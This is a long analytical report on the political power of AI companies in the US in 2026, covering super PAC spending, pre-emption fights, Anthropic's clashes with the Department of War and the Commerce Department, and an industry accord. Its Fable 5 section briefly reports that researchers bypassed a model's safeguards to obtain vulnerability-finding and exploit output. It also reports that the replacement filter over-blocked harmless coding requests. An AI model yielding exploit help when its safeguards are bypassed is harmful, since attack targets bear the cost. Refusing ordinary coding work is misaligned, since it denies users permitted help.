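Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when NDTV Profit counted 41 winners. In one, the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi lost to Scott Colom, according to ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026). NDTV Profit did not name the other race, so the final total could be 41 or 42.

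Anthropic's part in Public First is less direct than the table suggests. Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited force, because a gift that pays for the non-profit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

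The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By Sledge's count, the two networks put about 42% of their primary money into this one race. Bores lost in June even though Public First had outspent its rival by nearly two to one, so money alone can't explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future a supporter in Congress.

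Its victory also hurt its fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, though NDTV Profit puts the network's spending there at just over $4.1 million. Graham had taken over her late brother's seat in July and supported building data centres. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) reports that a Democratic group's advertisement claimed data centres were funding her campaign. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

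The AI money may have hurt her, but Republicans were losing all over the country. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) attributes their losses to an unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living. By December, Democrats had 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

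Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Republicans might have lost by more without his money, but even this much could not overcome the national mood.

AI was part of that mood. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The second figure is probably too high, since people often agree that an issue mattered when a pollster asks about it. Still, a politician who saw those results would hesitate to do an AI company a public favour.

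### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC network can have a high win rate because it backs candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the network's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance. The number expected to win would be

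40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

In that case, a network that backed 42 winners would have made no visible difference. Public First's record of 10 wins in 17 races looks worse, but its races could have been harder to win.

Counting seats also gives a small donation the same weight as a huge one. White's *Election results* tracks super PAC money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries. The industries achieved their aim in 80 of 88 seats where they had spent money in primaries, or 91%. But only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side, because some of the most expensive campaigns failed.

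Donors may have good reason to help a politician who doesn't need it, such as wanting a friendly hearing later. Leading the Future supported both parties so that it would have friends whichever won. Access is most useful for stopping legislation, since a bill usually needs the House's approval, 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature.

But politicians who give donors access may still disagree with them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails" for AI.

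A fair test of influence would therefore look at what politicians do in office. Researchers could pair members of Congress with similar prior views and districts, only one of whom received the network's help, and compare their later votes on AI. They would also have to allow for fear, because if the attack on Bores persuaded others to drop an AI bill, the network would have changed policy without spending anything on them. A bill that is never introduced leaves no votes to study, so researchers would have to rely on drafts and interviews. Nobody can carry out this test on the 2026 donations yet, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

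### Whose preferences predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over policy more generally. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning those richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups, most of them representing business, were for or against it. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

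Each number below is the estimated rise, in percentage points, in the probability of a policy change when that group's support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| Whose support | Considered alone | After allowing for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 64 | 3 |
| Affluent citizens | 81 | 76 |
| Interest groups | 59 | 56 |

Middle-income opinion seems to have a large effect on policy when considered alone. Once Gilens and Page accounted for affluent opinion and interest groups, that effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that ordinary Americans often got what they wanted, but only because affluent people wanted it too.

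Critics replied that the method can't cleanly separate the two groups' influence, because the groups' opinions had a correlation of 0.78. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the model could badly underestimate middle-income influence even where it was strong. *When Do the Rich Win?* (J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of them. The full model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

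Gilens and Page replied that many of those 185 disagreements were narrow, so a simple count of wins missed how strongly each side felt. They also argued that people who get a policy only when someone richer agrees have no power of their own, however often they get what they want. This is a reasonable point about power, but it doesn't make the estimate of 3 points reliable, because that estimate still depends on separating two sets of opinions that mostly moved together.

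These criticisms do less damage to the finding on interest groups, because the groups' positions had little correlation with public opinion. That finding is also closer to the case of an AI company, since the affluent people in the study were mostly professionals and managers rather than billionaires. But the data stop eight years before super PACs began, and groups that often lobby for changes likely to pass will look influential even if they aren't. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, so large majorities may now want AI regulation and still not get it.

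### Business power when voters are watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain why the AI networks got so little for their advertising. Culpepper studied who decided the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs because of these rules, but few voters take an interest in them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly because they had expertise and good lobbyists, and politicians deferred to them. Campaign donations mattered less. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, parties began to compete for votes on it and managers lost much of their advantage.

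One weakness in Culpepper's argument is that business may influence how prominent an issue becomes. A company that expects to lose a public fight will try to prevent one, so quiet issues may be quiet because business is powerful. He also studies only a few cases. Even so, AI has moved from being a quiet issue towards being a prominent one quickly enough to offer a rough test of his argument.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Export licences are a specialised subject, and Huang was close to the president. In autumn 2026 newspapers reported allegations that a major Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties then pushed for tighter export rules in the annual defence bill, and Democrats promised an investigation.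 Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. After Huang resigned, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate him. The company may still have had influence with Trump, or he may have had his own reasons for wanting Huang back.

Voters are watching data centres and jobs, but they are unlikely to follow the definitions in a bill. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. A court that read "developer" broadly could strike down many more state laws than one that read it narrowly. A company could gain more from influencing the definition of that word than from helping a candidate win a House seat, and voters probably wouldn't punish it.

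### When AI companies oppose each other

Public First gave politicians who favoured regulation a source of money independent of companies opposed to it. The two networks also attacked each other in public, which made it harder for either to keep its requests quiet. A united industry might have persuaded Congress that its preferred policy was what the experts recommended. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called apparent industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

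An opinion article in Truthout argues that the two sides serve the same end, because a debate about future dangers distracts people from present harms such as surveillance. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Stigler's theory gives reason for suspicion, since strict rules can protect established companies. But a rule that applies only above 10^26 operations would spare most small competitors, and Anthropic would have to obey it too. To know whether a company supports a safety rule out of conviction or self-interest, one would have to see how it responds to a rule that would mostly hurt that company.

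The rivalry offers little protection where the companies agree. All of them want cheap electricity, larger public contracts and no ban on using AI in government. The rivalry would offer even less protection if one firm became dominant, because its competitors might no longer have the money to oppose it.

### Who has won on pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the best test of the industry's power so far because companies have pursued it openly for more than a year. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025, by the CCIA's count, and many technology companies would prefer a single national standard. The table draws on the account of the CCIA's campaign and two articles from Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

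| Date | What happened | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | States |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Industry |
| Early 2026 | A Utah safety bill died in the state senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable" | Industry |
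| May 2026 | Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department sued | Industry |
| 2026 | Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the CCIA had asked for a veto | States |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act proposed limited pre-emption | Industry, if it passed |
| November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand | States |

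The industry has repeatedly failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. Republicans tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and a bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December no version had become law. The obstacles that help companies block regulation worked against them here because they needed a new law.

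They did better through the president, but he might have opposed state laws without any lobbying, since he has argued that regulation would hold America back in its competition with China. His help also may not last, because the next president could withdraw the executive order, and a court could reject the argument that federal agencies can override state laws without Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to introduce the bill again.

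Democrats can't easily impose their own policy either. They are four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes by the end of November. If Congress passes nothing, companies that want no federal safety rules will get their way, but states will keep writing their own rules. Meta has already put $20 million into a committee for state elections in California.

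On this record, AI companies have a great deal of influence in the United States but do not informally rule it. Their clearest successes concern how they are regulated, and several of those successes depend on one president. Even on regulation, the companies have lost votes by enormous margins.

### Europe and Britain

Campaign money buys less in Britain. A party that contested every seat in Great Britain in the 2024 general election could spend up to about £34 million nationally over the year before the vote. Public First spent roughly a third as much on Bores's primary alone. British law also bans political advertising on television and radio. In the European Union, the Commission drafts most laws, and its members don't run for election to their posts, so companies have to persuade them by means other than campaign money.

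AI companies lobby hard in the EU. In 2023, 77% of registered meetings on AI with high-level members of the European Commission were with industry, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act, which would have helped the company. Mistral won a partial victory at most, because the final law still regulated general-purpose models, though with lighter duties for many open-source ones. The French government also wanted to help a national company regardless of the lobbying.

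European governments also depend more on foreign suppliers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70% of the European cloud computing market. In July 2025 the British government signed a voluntary agreement with OpenAI to explore using its models in public services. The agreement doesn't oblige Britain to buy anything, but every ministry that adopts the models will find it harder to switch suppliers later.

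The American government can add to this pressure, as it did for Starlink in Gambia. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A British minister who wanted to regulate OpenAI strictly would have to consider what the American government might do to British exports, and whether the ministry could still process its paperwork if OpenAI withdrew its service, though the minister would not face a hostile super PAC at the next election.

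## Could the United States government bring a dominant AI firm under control?

AI companies have won favours from the American government, but it can also stop them selling their products. It used that power against Anthropic twice in 2026. In the first dispute, Anthropic rejected the military's terms and went to court. In the second, over its model Fable 5, the company obeyed the government's order the same day.

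### What the government can order

| Tool | What the government can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' and demand information | No court has decided whether it overrides an AI company's terms of use |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | They cover foreigners' access, not what a company builds |
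| Procurement | Refuse to buy, and keep some suppliers out of contractors' work | The Constitution forbids using it to punish speech |
| Security classification | Make people with access keep secrets | It generally covers only information the government owns, produces or controls |
| Antitrust law | Make a monopolist change its conduct or break it up | The government has to prove its case, which takes years |
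| Equity stakes | Vote, or veto decisions if the deal allows it | The company normally has to agree |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government command a firm's output. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, though President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Forcing a company to supply a product on terms it rejects would be harder. Under the Act's regulations, a company may turn down a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage limits are among those terms. A president also can't simply take over the company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized him to do so.

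Antitrust cases move slowly compared with AI development. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in 2024, but in September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The lead among AI models has changed hands many times in less than five years.

How much control an equity stake gives the government depends on its terms. In August 2025 the government turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%, but it has no seat on the board. The government's single "golden share" in US Steel gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies in June 2026, according to The Cairo Review. A veto like the one at US Steel could give the government a lot of say at Anthropic, whereas a 10% stake would give it little because the founders' company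 holds most of the general shareholder vote.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The military's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits led to a dispute. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

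On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it work without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

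Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and some other agencies up to six months to stop. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

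Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for the company on four of five claims in August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also found that the law concerned sabotage by adversaries and gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott. But she accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

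The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

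The courts also differed on what Anthropic could do to the military's systems. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that once a model is running on those systems, the company can't see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, was concerned that if Anthropic trained its contractual limits into Claude, a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Both points can be sound, because a copy on the government's own machines protects the government from being cut off, but it still depends on the company for what the next model will refuse to do.

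In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

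Neither side has fully yielded. The department never got Claude without the two limits, and Anthropic is still shut out of the military work that the second designation covers. The government thought it could replace Claude, and for some agencies this was fairly easy. The Treasury removed it within about a week, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. But in April Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a vulnerability-finding model with capabilities its rivals lacked. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using it.

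### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

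The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested other models and reported that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published all its evidence.

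On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power, some of which continued existing cooperation. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises. The letter also covered cooperation on future models.

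Anthropic therefore conceded much more over Fable 5 than in its dispute with the military. One likely reason is that the military ban mainly threatened its sales to the government and its contractors, while the export order cut off a new product's customers all over the world. Its legal position was also weaker. Lawfare considered the export order to have a more plausible legal basis than the supply-chain label, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary review of agency actions that had helped Anthropic in California. Anthropic also had less reason to resist on principle, since it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

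The department has often sent such letters to chip companies, as Just Security notes, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. The law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, according to the Harvard Law Review. No court has decided the issue because the two sides reached an agreement.

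Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a rival during those 18 days. If hospitals and tax offices had depended on Fable 5, the order would have shut down American public services as well as cutting off foreign users. To use such an order against a dominant firm, the government would have to either make the firm build a way to check users' nationality first or accept the disruption. Foreign governments would not have that choice, and could lose a system they depended on because of a letter from the US government.

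### How far has soft nationalisation gone?

The Cairo Review describes three stages of growing state control over AI companies that stay in private hands. In its forecast, the government considers outright nationalisation only if these stages fail or there is a crisis.

| Stage | What it involves | American practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Government testing, and reports on models, computing clusters and incidents | Widespread but mostly voluntary |
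| Conditional permission | A government say over training, release and who may use a model | Tried with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a settled process |
| Operational integration | Classified versions, military dependence, and government priority for computing power | Classified use has begun, but the government has no general control of capacity |

An executive order of 2 June 2026 belongs to the first stage. It rejected licensing and invited companies to give the government access to certain models before release, through a voluntary 30-day process. But according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation whatever the order says.

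The stages can come in a different order. Intelligence agencies were using Claude about two years before the government tried to control the release of a model. Dependence can weaken the second stage, because an agency that needs a new model has a reason to oppose delaying it.

The article names four events that could push the government further, including heavy military dependence and a major training run that officials discover too late. It also suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators, as Amazon did by warning about Fable 5.

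Absorption means that the state controls the firm's main decisions. The US government controlled one such decision, who could use two models, for 18 days. Anthropic still decided what to research, whom to hire and what to charge, and it kept the two military limits in place. China's ruling party has more ways to steer its AI companies, including limits on where their researchers may travel. The US government has so far mostly stopped companies from doing things, and it has not shown that it can make an unwilling company build what it wants.

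### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

On 29 September 2026 Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, companies are meant to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

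The companies apparently wrote the pledge themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the original Semafor report, traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, citing a source familiar with the matter. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed worries about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent other executives a draft before the meeting with Trump, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays Semafor's account. The unnamed source may have exaggerated Zuckerberg's role, but the six companies that signed the pledge were at least willing to accept its terms.

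If the report is right, the industry went from a dinner conversation to a presidential announcement in about a week, but the companies had spent more than a year failing to get Congress to override state AI laws. A voluntary accord could also help them by making binding rules seem less urgent. But the accord's text states that its measures might later become law, and outside audits could give Congress evidence to use against the companies.

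The accord is weaker evidence that the companies overruled the government. Trump had long opposed strict AI regulation, so Zuckerberg may have offered him something he already wanted. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon also felt able to stay out, and both companies attended without signing (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

### Do favours now depend on the president?

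In October 2025 the White House named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir among the donors to a new ballroom that Trump was building. Weeks earlier, Google's YouTube had agreed to put $22 million towards it to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei said the department disliked the company partly because it had not supported Trump.

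These gifts don't prove that anyone bought a decision. The Justice Department continued its antitrust cases against Google, and although OpenAI's president gave money, the company also had a product to sell. A better test would compare donors with non-donors that had similar products and disputes, but there are too few leading AI companies for that.

Punishments are better evidence of personal power. Federal agencies began dropping Anthropic on the day of Trump's post, before the formal designation. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS" (the president). Trump had similarly issued orders in 2025 against several law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. Nine firms made deals and promised about $940 million of free legal work, while four sued and won in the lower courts. Most of those firms evidently preferred making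 a deal to fighting a president, even when they had a good case.

The government's dependence on a firm can protect the firm from government control. After Elon Musk quarrelled with Trump in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the military and NASA to end. A dominant AI firm would be in a similar position, though the president could still target its owner, its foreign sales or its less important contracts.

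A firm can win favours faster under personal rule, but it can also lose them more easily. Suppose a company can get an executive order worth $100 million a year, but there is a 30% chance at the start of each year that the president withdraws it. If he has two years left in office and his successor cancels it, the order's expected value is $70 million in the first year and $49 million in the second, or $119 million in total. A law worth $50 million a year would bring in $500 million over ten years. This may be why AI companies still want Congress to override state laws even though Trump has already ordered his officials to challenge them.

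Unlike Suharto's cronies in Indonesia, who needed him to stay president, a dominant AI firm might be able to wait for Trump's term to end in January 2029, since his successor would need its systems too. But two years is a long time for a company that has to pay for data centres, and an owner facing prosecution might not want to wait.

### Who else has a say?

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will be able to summon executives and officials to testify, and to refuse to fund purchases of shares in AI companies. Some House members already sent Lutnick questions about the Fable 5 order in June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A new law could also settle the courts' disagreement by limiting supply-chain designations to foreign adversaries. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override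 a presidential veto, so Congress can investigate how the president treats AI companies more easily than it can change that treatment.

US states also have some power over AI firms. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, they secured commitments that its non-profit parent would keep control and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. Their leverage came from the restructuring, and neither state could have forced OpenAI to accept a military contract.

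Rival firms have helped both sides. OpenAI gave the Pentagon an alternative to Claude, and Amazon's report led to the Fable 5 order. But technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They had reason to, because a ruling that let the government blacklist one supplier over its contract terms could later harm others. If one firm became dominant, the government would have no alternative supplier. The firm might also have fewer allies in court, because weakened competitors could gain more from its defeat than from a precedent that protected them.
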